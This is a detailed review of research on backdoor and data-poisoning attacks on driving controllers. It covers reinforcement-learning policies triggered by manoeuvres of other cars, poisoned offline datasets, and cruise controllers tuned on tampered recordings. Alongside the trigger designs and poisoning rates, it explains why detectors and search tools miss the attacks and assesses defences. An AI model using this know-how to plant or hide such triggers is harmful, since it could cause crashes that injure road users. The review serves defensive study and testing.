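Unlike a plain network, the policy has a gated recurrent unit, a memory layer that carries forward a summary of earlier steps, and an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each surrounding vehicle. Both improve ordinary driving. On a simulated four-lane highway, a plain network averaged 24.3 m/s and crashed in 6% of runs, while the policy with both layers averaged 29.8 m/s and crashed in 4%. Designers therefore have a good reason to add memory, even though it also lets a policy recognise a planted manoeuvre.

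Yu and Liu tested four triggers: two on the highway, one on a two-way road where the car overtakes into oncoming traffic, and one in a roundabout. In one of the highway triggers, a car ahead in the right-hand lane pulls in front of the automated car while accelerating, holds its speed, then returns to its lane and slows down. Once the manoeuvre is complete, the backdoored policy takes actions intended to cause a crash. As on the ring, the attacker controls the training.

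On the two-way road, the attacker's manoeuvring car is two places ahead of the automated car, which hits the vehicle between them. The attacker isn't involved in the collision, so an investigator would have little reason to look at how the attacker's car was moving. This would suit someone who only wants to cause a crash, but not an insurance fraudster.

Yu and Liu also trained backdoored versions with only memory or only attention. The table gives the share of triggered runs that ended in a crash within the intended period.

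| Policy | Highway, first trigger | Highway, second trigger | Two-way road | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Memory only | 39% | 33% | 64% | 79% |
| Attention only | 4% | 5% | 0% | 31% |

With both parts, the crash came between 1.8 and 4.4 seconds after the trigger on average. Without a trigger, the backdoored policy's reward differed from the clean policy's by at most 3.1%. The largest difference was in the roundabout, where rewards vary so much from run to run that it could be chance.

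These success rates cover only backdoored policies, so they don't directly show how a clean policy would react to the same manoeuvres. A car that cuts in and then slows down could cause some crashes by itself. The attention-only policy is a rough substitute for a clean one, because it went through the same kind of poisoned training but hardly learned the backdoor. It crashed after at most 5% of triggers on the highway and none on the two-way road, so the manoeuvres there are nearly harmless without a working backdoor. The roundabout results are less clear, because this policy crashed in 36% of ordinary runs there. Some of the roundabout crashes counted as successful attacks would probably have happened anyway.

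*A Spatiotemporal Backdoor Attack Against Behavior-Oriented Decision Makers in Metaverse* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports similar figures for a later version, with over 98% attack success and under 1% change in clean performance. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the idea to teams of agents in games such as StarCraft, where an enemy unit's movements can be the trigger.

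### Poisoning a fixed dataset

The attacker in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* supplies data but does not control the training. Xuan Chen led the study and the earlier work on the BIRD detector. The attack targets offline reinforcement-learning agents, which learn only from a fixed collection of recorded drives. Each recorded step contains the traffic state, the action taken and the reward received.

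Unlike an agent that learns in a simulator, an offline agent can't try swerving off the road and discover that it ends badly. If the dataset pairs a certain traffic situation with a swerve and a good reward, the agent's only evidence against swerving is in the other recordings.

Developers of automated vehicles often pay outside firms to annotate their data. Scale AI is credited with annotating the public datasets nuScenes and PandaSet, and BDD100K was annotated through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Xuan Chen's team therefore assumes a dishonest annotator who can change the dataset but doesn't know which learning algorithm the developer will use. This attacker is much weaker and more realistic than the one on the ring. But the simulated attacker also adds whole drives and changes the recorded actions and rewards. A firm that only labels vehicles in sensor data would not normally supply drives,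 actions or rewards, so a company that collects or generates the drives seems a better fit.

A buyer could check for altered rewards by recomputing them from the recorded positions and looking for steps where the results differ from the recorded rewards. This is possible because MetaDrive, the simulator in these experiments, uses a known reward formula based mainly on progress along the road, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The experiments did not include this check, and it wouldn't catch an attacker who changed only the actions.

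### Describing a manoeuvre in temporal logic

To specify the triggers, the team used temporal logic, a formal language for stating what has to be true and when. Let $\mu_i(t)$ mean that vehicle $i$ is inside a chosen region of the road at time $t$. The basic statements are

$$\text{Reach: } \mathbf{F}_{[t_1,t_2]}\,\mu_i(t), \qquad \text{Stay: } \mathbf{G}_{[t_1,t_2]}\,\mu_i(t), \qquad \text{Avoid: } \mathbf{G}_{[t_1,t_2]}\,\neg\mu_i(t).$$

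$\mathbf{F}$ means "at some time between $t_1$ and $t_2$", $\mathbf{G}$ means "for the whole of that time", and $\neg$ means "not". For two cars that pass the automated car together, both have to reach their regions within their time windows:

$$\Phi = \mathbf{F}_{[t_1,t_2]}\,\mu_1(t)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}_{[t_3,t_4]}\,\mu_2(t).$$

Software then scores a recorded trajectory against the formula. A positive score means the vehicles performed the manoeuvre, and a negative score shows how far they were from doing so. In the usual scoring method, $\mathbf{F}$ takes the highest score in the time window, $\mathbf{G}$ takes the lowest, and $\wedge$ takes the lower of the two scores it joins. Suppose the first car gets 0.4 metres inside its region while the second stays 3 metres short. The score is then −3, which counts as a near-miss.

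The language is just as useful to a tester, who could describe a suspicious manoeuvre, search driving logs for every occurrence, and check what the controller did next.

The study uses three manoeuvres as triggers. In the simplest, two cars pass the automated car at the same time, one on each side. In another, one car passes while a second overtakes. In the most complex, a car ahead on the left brakes suddenly while another overtakes. The planted response is either a sudden left turn or sudden braking, which gives six combinations of trigger and response.

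### Results by agent and map

The team trained five kinds of offline agent:

- Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions.
- BC-safe does the same but uses only drives with a low safety cost, a measure of how risky the driving was.
- BCQ looks for higher rewards while staying close to the recorded actions.
- COptiDICE also looks for higher rewards, but with limits on how it estimates them.
- CDT is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained with safety constraints.

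Each agent drove 100 runs on each of three maps. The harder maps include crossroads and roundabouts. The table shows how often a backdoored agent failed to reach its destination safely, first without the trigger and then with it.

| Agent | Easy map | Medium map | Hard map |
|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | 0% → 100% | 15% → 100% | 33% → 100% |
| BCQ | 0% → 69% | 28% → 83% | 37% → 78% |
| Behaviour cloning | 33% → 90% | 45% → 71% | 35% → 31% |
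| BC-safe | 35% → 92% | 48% → 73% | 36% → 71% |
| CDT | 15% → 73% | 32% → 69% | 34% → 65% |

Some of these agents drive badly even without the trigger, so the attack's effect has to be judged against their normal failure rate. Behaviour cloning on the hard map failed no more often with the trigger than without it, although the trigger did push the car further off its usual path. COptiDICE collected the highest normal rewards of the five on the medium and hard maps and was also the easiest to backdoor. CDT was somewhat harder to backdoor, and the team suspects this is because it picks its actions partly at random and so sometimes avoids the planted one.

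On the hard map, the backdoored BCQ agent failed in 37% of runs even without a trigger, while the clean agent failed in none. That result would have alarmed a buyer. The clean agent's 0% may be a mistake, though, since the same agent failed in 22% of runs on the easier medium map.

More complicated manoeuvres were harder to plant as triggers. When the planted response was a left turn, COptiDICE failed every time after two cars passed together. After the combined braking and overtaking manoeuvre, it failed in 90%, 73% and 56% of runs on the easy, medium and hard maps.

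#### The share of poisoned data

In the main experiments, the team poisoned 10% of the data, compared with 1% on the ring, and added an equal number of near-misses. Poisoning a larger share made ordinary driving worse. COptiDICE's normal reward on the hard map fell from 268 at 10% to 180 at 30% and 67 at 40%.

An auditor should be able to spot the poisoning in a dataset where one drive in ten contains an unexplained swerve or emergency stop. The poisoned drives were also typically much shorter than normal ones and had low total rewards and low safety costs. The team considers the effect on the overall dataset negligible, but an auditor could start with the short drives. Filtering by safety cost alone fails, because BC-safe's training data included the poisoned drives on the basis of their low costs.

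#### Smoothing, noise and fog

Smoothing the training data, by averaging the agent's recorded actions over neighbouring steps, worked better against the sudden-braking backdoor than the paper's cautious summary suggests. Failures dropped from 100% to 21%, 24% and 31% on the three maps. On the medium and hard maps, backdoored COptiDICE agents fail about that often without any trigger, so little of the backdoor may have been left. The paper doesn't report how smoothing affected ordinary driving.

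With the left-turn backdoor, the failure rate stayed at 100% after smoothing. Even a weakened turn can take a car off the road, whereas weakened braking only slows it down. Automatic emergency braking wouldn't reliably help either, since it reacts to obstacles ahead and the backdoor steers the car out of its lane. With DP-SGD, which adds noise during training, the failure rate stayed at 100% for both the left-turn and braking responses.

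The backdoor also worked in simulated fog, which set 5% of the laser distance readings to zero. In these conditions, the COptiDICE agent on the medium map failed in 39% of runs without the trigger and 89% with it. A defender therefore can't rely on random errors of that size to cancel this kind of trigger, but could choose the noise more carefully.

PolicyCleanse searches for movements of an opponent that make an agent fail, which is very close to this problem, but the team did not try it, on the grounds that it assumes static patches as triggers. Yu and Liu argue that a trigger spread over a sequence is harder to find this way, which is plausible and worth testing.

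### When the wrong manoeuvre sets it off

A backdoor can also respond to manoeuvres that resemble its trigger. An agent that had learned to swerve when two cars passed together also swerved when only one passed, because the two situations look similar to it.

The team corrected this by adding manoeuvres that resemble the trigger to the training data, each with the right action. Without these examples, agents trained on the two-car trigger failed in every run that contained only a similar manoeuvre, and agents trained on the trigger that combines passing and overtaking failed in 78% to 89% of such runs. With them, the failure rates fell to between 0% and 13%, no higher than in ordinary driving on the same maps.

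The tests apparently reused the vehicle set-ups that had produced the near-misses for training, so they show only that the agent handles near-misses it has already seen. New ones could still trigger the backdoor. For example, the team wanted the backdoor to respond to cars passing at 60 mph, but it responded at anything from 25 to 80 mph, and training on near-misses at other speeds did not fix this.

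False activations help a tester because the controller also reacts to manoeuvres that only resemble the intended trigger, so the tester doesn't have to guess the exact one. Whenever a controller swerves or brakes for no apparent reason, the tester should save the movements of all nearby vehicles from the preceding seconds and replay them in a simulator. Removing one vehicle at a time, or shifting its timing, shows which movements the fault depends on. Poorly trained controllers without a backdoor also make odd mistakes, so a single unexplained swerve is weak evidence of one. Ordinary error would be a much less likely explanation if the controller took the same strong action after the same manoeuvre on different roads and at different speeds.

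### Rare for one car, common for a fleet

An attacker wants the trigger to be rare so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident. Xuan Chen's team checked how often its three trigger manoeuvres occur in NGSIM, a collection of vehicle movements recorded at four US locations in 2005 and 2006. Two cars passing together made up 0.130% of all passing events, and the figures for the other two manoeuvres were 0.100% and 0.065%.

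These are shares of passing events, so how often a trigger would occur per hour depends on how often vehicles pass. If other vehicles passed a car 20 times an hour, it would meet the two-car manoeuvre about once every 38 hours. A single test car could easily miss that, but a fleet of 100 would meet it about every 23 minutes. The estimates are rough because the team searched with simplified definitions. For the braking manoeuvre, it only checked whether a car stayed about 50 feet ahead for three seconds.

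If traffic spent 0.01% of the time in the region of a snapshot trigger like those on the ring, and the controller acted ten times a second, the trigger would come up about once every 17 minutes on average. A manoeuvre is usually rarer because it requires several conditions in the right order. But multiplying their separate probabilities would underestimate how often it occurs, because a car that has just pulled out to overtake is very likely to pull in again.

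Yu and Liu don't report how often the backdoor activates by accident. In their plotted simulations, some other cars drove much like the attacker's car but at the wrong positions relative to the automated car, and the backdoor did not activate.

### What a single moment leaves out

A detector that checks traffic states one at a time could miss Yu and Liu's highway trigger, because each state is ordinary on its own, such as a car ahead in the next lane or in the same lane. The trigger is distinctive only in the order and timing of its states, which this kind of detector does not check.

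Yu and Liu tested spectral signatures and activation clustering on 24,000 samples, of which 494 were poisoned. As on the ring, both detectors failed to separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones, and for some actions the clusters nearly swapped the two groups. They conclude that a working defence has to examine sequences of states.

A trigger made of manoeuvres may still be detectable in the network's internal activity. To respond to the manoeuvre with a harmful action, the policy must have some trace of it in memory. Activation clustering uses activations from a layer after the memory, so the trace should be available there, even if sorting samples into two groups doesn't reveal it. The neuron-range detector that Vyas and colleagues tested on a grid game might do better, but nobody appears to have tried it on a driving policy with memory.

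A complete scan of the inputs is practical for the ring controller but not for Yu and Liu's policy, which receives 49 numbers at each step, or 245 over a five-step manoeuvre. Trying only two values for each would give more than $10^{73}$ combinations. A tester has to simulate plausible manoeuvres instead, which limits the search to things that vehicles can do.

Some of the offline agents may not recognise a manoeuvre. The study describes their input as a single set of current measurements, mostly distances to surrounding objects, and mentions no memory for the simpler agents. An agent without memory can react only to where two cars are at one moment, not to how they came to be level with each other. This would explain why a passing speed of 25 mph worked as well as 80 mph, and why one passing car was so easily mistaken for two. If so, a detector that checks single moments might work better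 against these backdoors than against Yu and Liu's.

The agents in both studies each drive one car, and their goal is to reach its destination quickly and safely, not to smooth traffic. Neither study measured the effect on the vehicles behind. The ring controller has no memory, so it couldn't recognise a sequence of movements. A smoothing controller with memory could, and the sequence wouldn't need a lane change or a second car, because a driver ahead could produce one by repeatedly speeding up and slowing down.

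## Adaptive cruise control tuned on poisoned data

A driver ahead who repeatedly speeds up and slows down can also trigger a backdoor in adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind the one in front. *BADControl*, by Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026), demonstrates an attack on controllers that contain no neural network. They have only three or four adjustable parameters, compared with about 67,000 in the ring controller. Engineers choose these parameters using recorded drives, and the attacker alters the recordings. The resulting car follows safely in everyday traffic, but when the traffic ahead changes speed at one particular rhythm, it reacts too late and too strongly and can hit the car in front.

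### How recorded drives set the gains

The study covers two standard kinds of controller. PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control works from the error $e_k$, which is the measured distance minus the desired distance at time step $k$:

$$u_k = K_p\,e_k + K_i\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i T_s + K_d\,\frac{e_k-e_{k-1}}{T_s}.$$

Here $u_k$ is the acceleration command and $T_s$ is the length of a step. The first term is proportional to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. With invented gains of $K_p = 0.1$, $K_i = 0$ and $K_d = 0.5$, a car that is 5 metres too far back, with the gap growing by 1 m/s, accelerates at 1 m/s².

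LQR (linear-quadratic regulator) control multiplies several measurements by one gain each and adds up the results. For cruise control, the measurements are the distance, the relative speed, the car's own acceleration and the accumulated distance error. The gains are the ones that minimise a total cost,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(x_k^{\top} Q\, x_k + u_k^{\top} R\, u_k\right),$$

where $x_k$ lists the deviations from the desired state. The weights $Q$ and $R$ determine how much a deviation costs compared with a strong command.

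Minimising this cost requires knowing how the car responds to commands, which engineers learn from recorded drives. *On Tikhonov Regularization for Direct and Indirect Data-Driven LQR Control* (2026) describes the classical approach, which estimates a model of the car from the data and then solves the LQR problem as if the model were exact. Burbano and colleagues attacked a newer method from *On the Certainty-Equivalence Approach to Direct Data-Driven LQR Design* (Dörfler, Tesi and De Persis, 2021), which computes the gains from the recordings in a single step. For PID, they attacked Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning, in which engineers specify how the car should respond and software finds the three gains that, according to the recordings, come closest to that response. All of these methods assume the recordings are accurate, so false recordings produce the wrong gains.

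A supplier of driving data could plant such errors, and so could anyone who tampers with the data loggers in a test fleet. Unlike the attacker on the ring, who retrained the network, this attacker doesn't need to control the tuning. However, the attacker needs a model of how the vehicle moves to choose the errors, and the published method also requires knowledge of the tuning procedure.

### A weakness at one frequency

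*Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021), by its own account the first analysis of poisoned control data, found that very small changes to the data could make controllers much worse. In *Stealthy Sensor Attacks Against Direct Data-Driven Controllers* (2025), the attacker misleads the operator into learning an unstable controller, one whose errors grow by themselves. Because a car with an unstable controller would probably fail its first test drive, Burbano and colleagues required the poisoned controller to stay stable, so that the car returns to its set distance after any single small disturbance.

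What they changed was the controller's response to repeated disturbances. Suppose the car ahead speeds up and slows down smoothly at $\omega$ radians per second, so that one cycle takes $2\pi/\omega$ seconds. Once the following car has settled into the rhythm, its distance error rises and falls at the same rate. The frequency gain is the size of that response divided by the size of the disturbance. It differs from one frequency to another, and its highest value is called the H-infinity norm:

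$$\lVert G\rVert_\infty = \sup_{\omega}\ \sigma_{\max}\big(G(e^{j\omega})\big).$$

$G$ describes the car and its controller together. With one disturbance and one measured quantity, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the gain at a given frequency. With several, it is the largest gain any combination of disturbances can produce at that frequency.

Engineers usually give the gain in decibels (20 times its base-10 logarithm), so 0 dB means the response is as large as the disturbance. The gain of the poisoned cruise controllers peaked at 3.3 dB for PID and 14.31 dB for LQR, or factors of about 1.5 and 5.2. If the disturbance and the response were both distances, a 1-metre swing at the worst frequency would become a 5.2-metre swing under the LQR controller. The paper doesn't give the units of the disturbance and response, so the two peaks may not be directly comparable.

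The poisoned gains make the car brake and accelerate slightly out of step with the traffic, so each cycle leaves it with a larger error than a well-tuned car would have. The effect resembles pushing a swing, where pushes add up when they match its rhythm.

A controller with three or four gains applies the same formula in every traffic state, so it can't give wrong commands in only one small region of states, as a neural network can. Poisoning instead shifts all of its commands a little, and the fault appears only when traffic speeds up and slows down at certain frequencies. Poor tuning could also produce a harmful peak in the controller's frequency response by accident, so the gains alone wouldn't show whether somebody had planted it.

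#### How small the false entries can be

The false entries can be tiny. For a lane-keeping controller, Burbano and colleagues altered 10% of the data by no more than 0.1% of the largest recorded value. The peak gain rose from 0 to 7.96 dB, a factor of 2.5. If the largest value were 20, no entry would be off by more than 0.02, which would look like sensor noise. A data check that searches for implausible values would therefore find nothing. With changes 60% smaller, poisoning 10% of the data raised the peak to only 1.03 dB, but poisoning half of it raised the peak to 9.43 dB. (The paper attributes these results to the LQR controller, but elsewhere it gives 7.96 dB as the peak for PID and 5.44 dB for LQR, so one of the labels may be wrong.)

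### Cruise control in CARLA

Burbano and colleagues tested the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator that models vehicles in more detail than SUMO. The attacker drives at the front, a car with clean cruise control follows, and the car with the poisoned controller comes third. The clean car copies the attacker's changes of speed, which passes the rhythm on to the poisoned car. The poisoned car then hits the clean one, and the attacker drives away undamaged.

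The simulations covered speeds of 72, 88 and 104 km/h and set distances of 15 and 20 metres. The team counted a run as successful if the third car hit the second.

| Controller | Attacker's maximum acceleration (m/s²) | Crashes, clean controller | Crashes, poisoned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.5 to 3 | 0% | 33% |
| PID | 3.5 to 5 | 0% | 100% |
| LQR | 0.5 to 3 | 0% | 78% |
| LQR | 3.5 to 5 | 0% | 100% |

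The zeros for the clean controllers matter most because they show that the attacker's driving wasn't dangerous enough by itself to cause a crash. The other percentages come from a grid of chosen speeds, distances and accelerations, so they show which conditions are severe enough for a crash but aren't estimates of how often an attack would work on a real road.

In one run with the LQR controller, the attacker braked and accelerated in a cycle of about 11 seconds (a frequency of 0.55 rad/s), never harder than 2.5 m/s². The cars were driving at 72 km/h with a set distance of 15 metres. The attacker braked first, then started to accelerate at 5.5 seconds, but the poisoned car kept braking and didn't accelerate until 7 seconds. It then overshot to 100 km/h. The attacker braked again at 11 seconds, but the poisoned car didn't slow down until 12 seconds, too late to avoid a collision at a speed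 difference of 19.5 km/h.

The manoeuvre is much more noticeable than the triggers on the ring. If the braking builds up and fades smoothly over 5.5 seconds, a peak of 2.5 m/s² slows the attacker from 72 km/h to about 40. A peak of 3.5 m/s², the lowest setting at which every run ended in a crash, slows the car to about 28 km/h, and 5 m/s² almost stops it. Other drivers would notice someone doing this every 11 seconds on a highway, and an investigator with camera footage would have an obvious suspect. Congested traffic also makes cars slow down and speed up repeatedly, so it could set off the backdoor by accident if the rhythm matched. Burbano and colleagues don't report how often that would happen.

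The attacker does not have to drive precisely. Adding random errors to the attacker's commands did not change the number of crashes at first. When the errors were two thirds larger, 60% of the crashes still occurred. The attack failed when the errors shifted too much of the attacker's movement away from the trigger frequency.

#### Short gaps and missing safeguards

The set distances in these tests were short for the speeds. A gap of 15 metres at 104 km/h is about half a second of driving, and the longest gap in time, 20 metres at 72 km/h, is one second. The simulated human drivers in Jang and colleagues' highway study kept a gap of 1.24 seconds plus 2 metres. A longer gap would leave the poisoned car more room for error, so the attacker would probably have to drive more violently or continue for more cycles.

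Short gaps are dangerous even with clean controllers. In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) used the CARLA simulator to search for ways a lead driver could make ordinary adaptive cruise control crash. When the lead driver followed fixed patterns, most collisions occurred with the following distance set to 5 to 7 metres, and none occurred at 14 metres or more. Freely chosen manoeuvres also caused crashes at larger distances, especially at higher speeds. The backdoor tests at 15 and 20 metres therefore started at roughly the distance where clean cruise control becomes hard to crash, and the poisoning removed the protection that the larger gap gives.

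Burbano and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated cars also had no anomaly detection and could not take evasive action. An independent emergency brake would at least have reduced the collision speed.

### Lane keeping and small robots

Burbano and colleagues also poisoned controllers that steer a car to keep it in its lane. The trigger is a series of evenly spaced patches on the road that make the camera's estimate of the lane centre swing back and forth. At its furthest point, the car with the poisoned PID controller had 62% of its width across the lane line, and the car with the poisoned LQR controller had 43%. The clean cars stayed at 0% because the team chose a disturbance just strong enough to make a clean car touch the line. The comparison shows how much the poisoning enlarged the swing, but it doesn't show that a clean car would stay in its lane under a stronger disturbance.

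In a physical test, one small robotic vehicle followed another at 1 m/s in a laboratory. The set distances ranged from 0.7 to 1.5 metres, and the trigger frequency was 0.70 rad/s, a cycle of about 9 seconds. When the leader varied its speed by up to 0.25 m/s, the follower with the poisoned controller crashed in 50% of the runs. With variations of up to 0.5 and 0.75 m/s, it crashed every time. The follower with the clean controller never crashed.

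The result at 0.25 m/s suggests that a high gain made the poisoned robot less safe than one that ignored the leader. If the leader's speed rose and fell smoothly around 1 m/s, a follower driving at a constant 1 m/s would have lost at most about 0.7 metres of its gap, so it could have crashed only at the shortest set distance. The poisoned robot crashed in 50% of runs. If the team spread its runs evenly over the four distances, some of those crashes happened at set distances of 0.9 metres or more.

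These are the only physical crashes in the backdoor experiments covered so far. The team ran each attack only three times. It also built the poisoned controller itself and installed it in the robot, so the test doesn't show whether a manufacturer would have noticed the altered data.

### Why the search tool found almost nothing

Burbano and colleagues used Acero, a program that searches for driving manoeuvres that make an automated vehicle crash, to see whether a tester would discover the fault. *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Acero and reported 219 successful attacks on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and 122 on Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars. Acero is therefore good at finding ordinary weaknesses.

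Acero builds a manoeuvre one step at a time:

1. It tries out several throttle, brake and steering commands for the attacking car in the simulator.
2. After each one, it calculates how close the victim has come to a crash, for example from the time to collision, and rewinds the simulation.
3. It keeps the command that brought the victim closest to a crash and moves on to the next step.

It also rejects commands that would break traffic rules or endanger the attacking car.

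Burbano and colleagues ran Acero 30 times on each poisoned controller, for more than 15 hours per controller. Acero found no crash for LQR and one for PID. They don't report running it on the clean controllers, so the PID crash may come from the backdoor or from a weakness the clean controller also has.

The search fails because the trigger has to reduce the danger of a collision before increasing it. In the simulated crash, the attacker speeds up between 5.5 and 11 seconds, and the car in the middle pulls away from the poisoned car, so the time to collision rises or becomes undefined. A search that always picks the lowest time to collision rejects this acceleration and tends to choose more braking. But one long braking manoeuvre does not alternate between speeding up and slowing down, and the poisoned controller handles it without a crash.

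Acero's limits on the attacking car may have contributed. Song and colleagues capped the throttle and brake at 60% of their full range to exclude manoeuvres that look obviously malicious. Burbano and colleagues don't say whether they kept this limit. If they did, Acero may have been unable to reach the accelerations at which the backdoor always caused a crash.

Searching over whole manoeuvres should work better, because it can account for a phase that looks harmless but contributes to a later crash. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues' search simulates a complete manoeuvre, scores the outcome and uses the score to choose the next manoeuvre to try. Although Burbano and Cardenas worked on both studies, *BADControl* doesn't report running that search on the poisoned controllers.

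#### Sweeping the frequencies

A tester could also look for the peak directly by simulating a leader whose speed oscillates at one frequency after another and measuring how strongly the follower responds. Testing thirty frequencies between 0.1 and 3 rad/s, with ten cycles each, would take about an hour and a half of simulated driving. The test frequencies needn't match the trigger exactly, because the gain of such a simple controller changes smoothly with frequency, so neighbouring frequencies would also show a raised response.

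Manufacturers already have a reason to run such a sweep, since a similar gain determines whether a disturbance grows as it passes along a line of cars. Burbano and colleagues use the peak gain to judge their defences but don't test it as a detector, though it looks like the obvious choice for these controllers.

An engineer who has the gains and a model of the car can calculate the response without any simulated driving. The model must not be fitted to the poisoned recordings, however. The tuning method chose gains that work well for a car with the behavior in those recordings, so a model fitted to the same data could make the controller look fine. A sweep with the real vehicle, or with a model based on separately collected data, avoids this problem.

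### Regularisation works for PID but not always for LQR

As a first defence, Burbano and colleagues tried regularisation, which adds a penalty during tuning to discourage extreme solutions. The table gives the peak gain of the poisoned controllers. The team tried penalty weights from 0.01 to 100 and reported the best result for each controller.

| Controller | Without regularisation | With regularisation |
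|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 3.3 dB | 0.93 dB |
| Cruise control, LQR | 14.31 dB | 14.31 dB |
| Lane keeping, PID | 7.96 dB | 3.67 dB |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 5.44 dB | 0 dB |

For PID, the penalty applies to the three gains themselves, so a stronger penalty weakens every reaction. The penalty lowered the cruise controller's peak from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.1. An extreme penalty would remove the backdoor, but it would also disable the cruise control, because all three gains would approach zero and the car would no longer respond to the one ahead. The paper doesn't report how well the car still follows at the chosen penalty, which a defender needs to know.

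In the LQR method, the penalty applies to an intermediate quantity in the calculation, so the gains can still come out badly. Dörfler and colleagues designed the penalty to make the result agree with the least-squares model that best fits the recordings. As the penalty grows, the gains approach those an engineer would get by fitting that model and trusting it completely. This makes sense when the errors in the data are random, but if an attacker has chosen them, the best-fitting model is misleading and a stronger penalty ties the controller more closely to it. That probably explains why the cruise controller's peak stayed at a factor of 5.2. In lane keeping, the same penalty removed the excess gain completely, so the outcome depends on the vehicle task and the data.

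### Limiting the gain for every possible poisoning

Burbano and colleagues' second defence, for LQR only, assumes that the recordings may be wrong and limits the damage. The defender states how large the errors could be, writes this limit as $\varepsilon$, and looks for gains $K$ that solve

$$\min_K\ L(K)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert G_K\rVert_\infty \le \gamma\ \text{ for every tampering of size up to }\varepsilon .$$

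$L(K)$ measures how badly the controller performs according to the recordings as they stand, and $\gamma$ is the highest peak gain the defender will accept.

As an invented example, suppose that in the recordings a certain brake command slows the car by 1 m/s each second, and errors could have shifted this figure by up to 0.1. The real car might then slow by anything from 0.9 to 1.1 m/s each second. The controller has to keep its peak gain below $\gamma$ for every value in this range, so the defender doesn't try to work out which one is right. An attacker who stays within the 0.1 limit can still influence the choice of gains but can't push the peak above $\gamma$.

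Infinitely many cars are consistent with the recordings, so a computer can't check them one at a time. Kaminaga and Sasahara (2025), in *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation*, proved a theorem that replaces these checks with a single matrix inequality, which standard software can solve. For common types of data error, the condition is exact, so if the inequality has no solution, the recordings are too poor to support this kind of guarantee for any controller.

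This can happen when the recorded drives vary too little compared with the permitted errors. If the test driver rarely braked, for instance, small errors could hide almost any braking behaviour, and no single controller would suit every car that fits the data. The remedy is to record more varied driving or justify a smaller $\varepsilon$.

The version in *BADControl* is more cautious than its stated limit requires. To fit the theorem, Burbano and colleagues replaced the limit on each recorded value with a limit on the errors as a whole. With four state variables, one command and 1,000 time steps, the guarantee would then cover an error of about 95 times $\varepsilon$ in a single value, provided the others were correct. The extra caution could reduce performance somewhat, or prevent the software from finding a solution where a tighter description of the errors would have allowed one.

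This guarantee holds even if an attacker changes every record, as long as each change is small, whereas the certificates for offline reinforcement learning assume a limit on how many examples were changed. It fails if the attacker makes larger changes than the defender assumed. It also relies on a linear model of the car, which is accurate only near normal driving conditions and doesn't cover brakes at their limit.

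The paper gives no figure for how much this protection degrades normal driving. In the appendix's plot of gain against frequency, the curve for the protected cruise controller has no large peak, even when the controller is tuned on poisoned data, and it follows the clean controller's curve very closely. That is encouraging, because the response across all frequencies determines how a linear controller reacts to any small disturbance. But the plot spans about 80 dB, so a difference of 1 dB, which is a 12% change in the size of the response, would be hard to see. Burbano and colleagues also write that the attacker couldn't cause crashes in several simulations with the defence, but they don't say how many they ran or at what speeds and distances.

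## How far the harm spreads in mixed traffic

A poisoned cruise controller amplifies a disturbance within one car. How far the disturbance spreads depends on the vehicles behind, most of which are not compromised. On the simulated ring road, those vehicles turned one car's needless braking into a jam. The effects seem smaller on a freeway, which has several lanes and no loop, at least while few vehicles are compromised.

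### When a speed dip grows

Suppose a car briefly slows by 1 m/s and each driver behind slows by 5% more than the car ahead. The twentieth follower slows by $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.7 m/s. If each driver slows by 5% less instead, the twentieth slows by only about 0.36 m/s. Traffic in which slowdowns shrink this way is called string stable. Real drivers don't amplify a slowdown by a fixed percentage, but the example shows how much a small difference in drivers' reactions matters over a long line of cars.

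If a 1 m/s dip in speed grows by 5% with each follower, it takes 28 followers to stop traffic moving at the ring's 3.8 m/s and 62 to stop traffic moving at 20 m/s. On an open road, the wave moves away from the car that caused it and may reach a large gap before it has grown that much. On a ring, the wave returns to that car after 20 drivers. If the car passes the dip on unchanged, the drivers enlarge it again, and by the end of the second lap it would be about 7 m/s, more than the traffic's speed. If the car passes on only a tenth of each dip, a 1 m/s dip shrinks to 0.27 m/s after one lap, and the wave dies out over further laps. This is why one good controller can calm a whole ring, and why tampering with it does so much damage there.

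On an open road, a smoothing car helps only the vehicles behind it. Suppose every 25th vehicle has a smoothing controller and one of them is compromised. If each human driver amplifies a slowdown by 5%, a 1 m/s dip in the compromised car's speed grows to about 3.2 m/s after 24 drivers, and then the next working controller can absorb it. That protection fails if the next controller has the same backdoor. This is likely within a fleet, because the cars usually run copies of one network. The wave from the first car might also push the next one into its trigger region. Testing this would take a simulation with several backdoored cars on a long road.

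### Shorter gaps cause crashes, longer gaps cause delays

Most studies of how compromised vehicles affect traffic model generic malicious control rather than backdoors. The researchers change a car's acceleration or falsify its measurements directly, without a trigger or tampered training. Their results still apply in part, because the drivers behind respond to how the car moves, whatever the cause. But a backdoor stays dormant most of the time, so these results are of little use for estimating how often one would cause harm.

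Wang, Shang and Stern (2024), in *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles*, attacked a standard model of adaptive cruise control. (Raphael Stern also led the ring experiment with real cars.) In the notation used for the Intelligent Driver Model, the untampered controller sets the acceleration

$$a = k_1\,(s - \eta - \tau v) - k_2\,\Delta v,$$

where $s$ is the gap, $v$ the car's speed and $\Delta v$ the closing speed. The car aims for a gap of $\eta$ at standstill plus $\tau$ seconds of driving, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly it reacts. For this controller, their general criterion for string stability simplifies to

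$$\tau^2 k_1 + 2\tau k_2 > 2.$$

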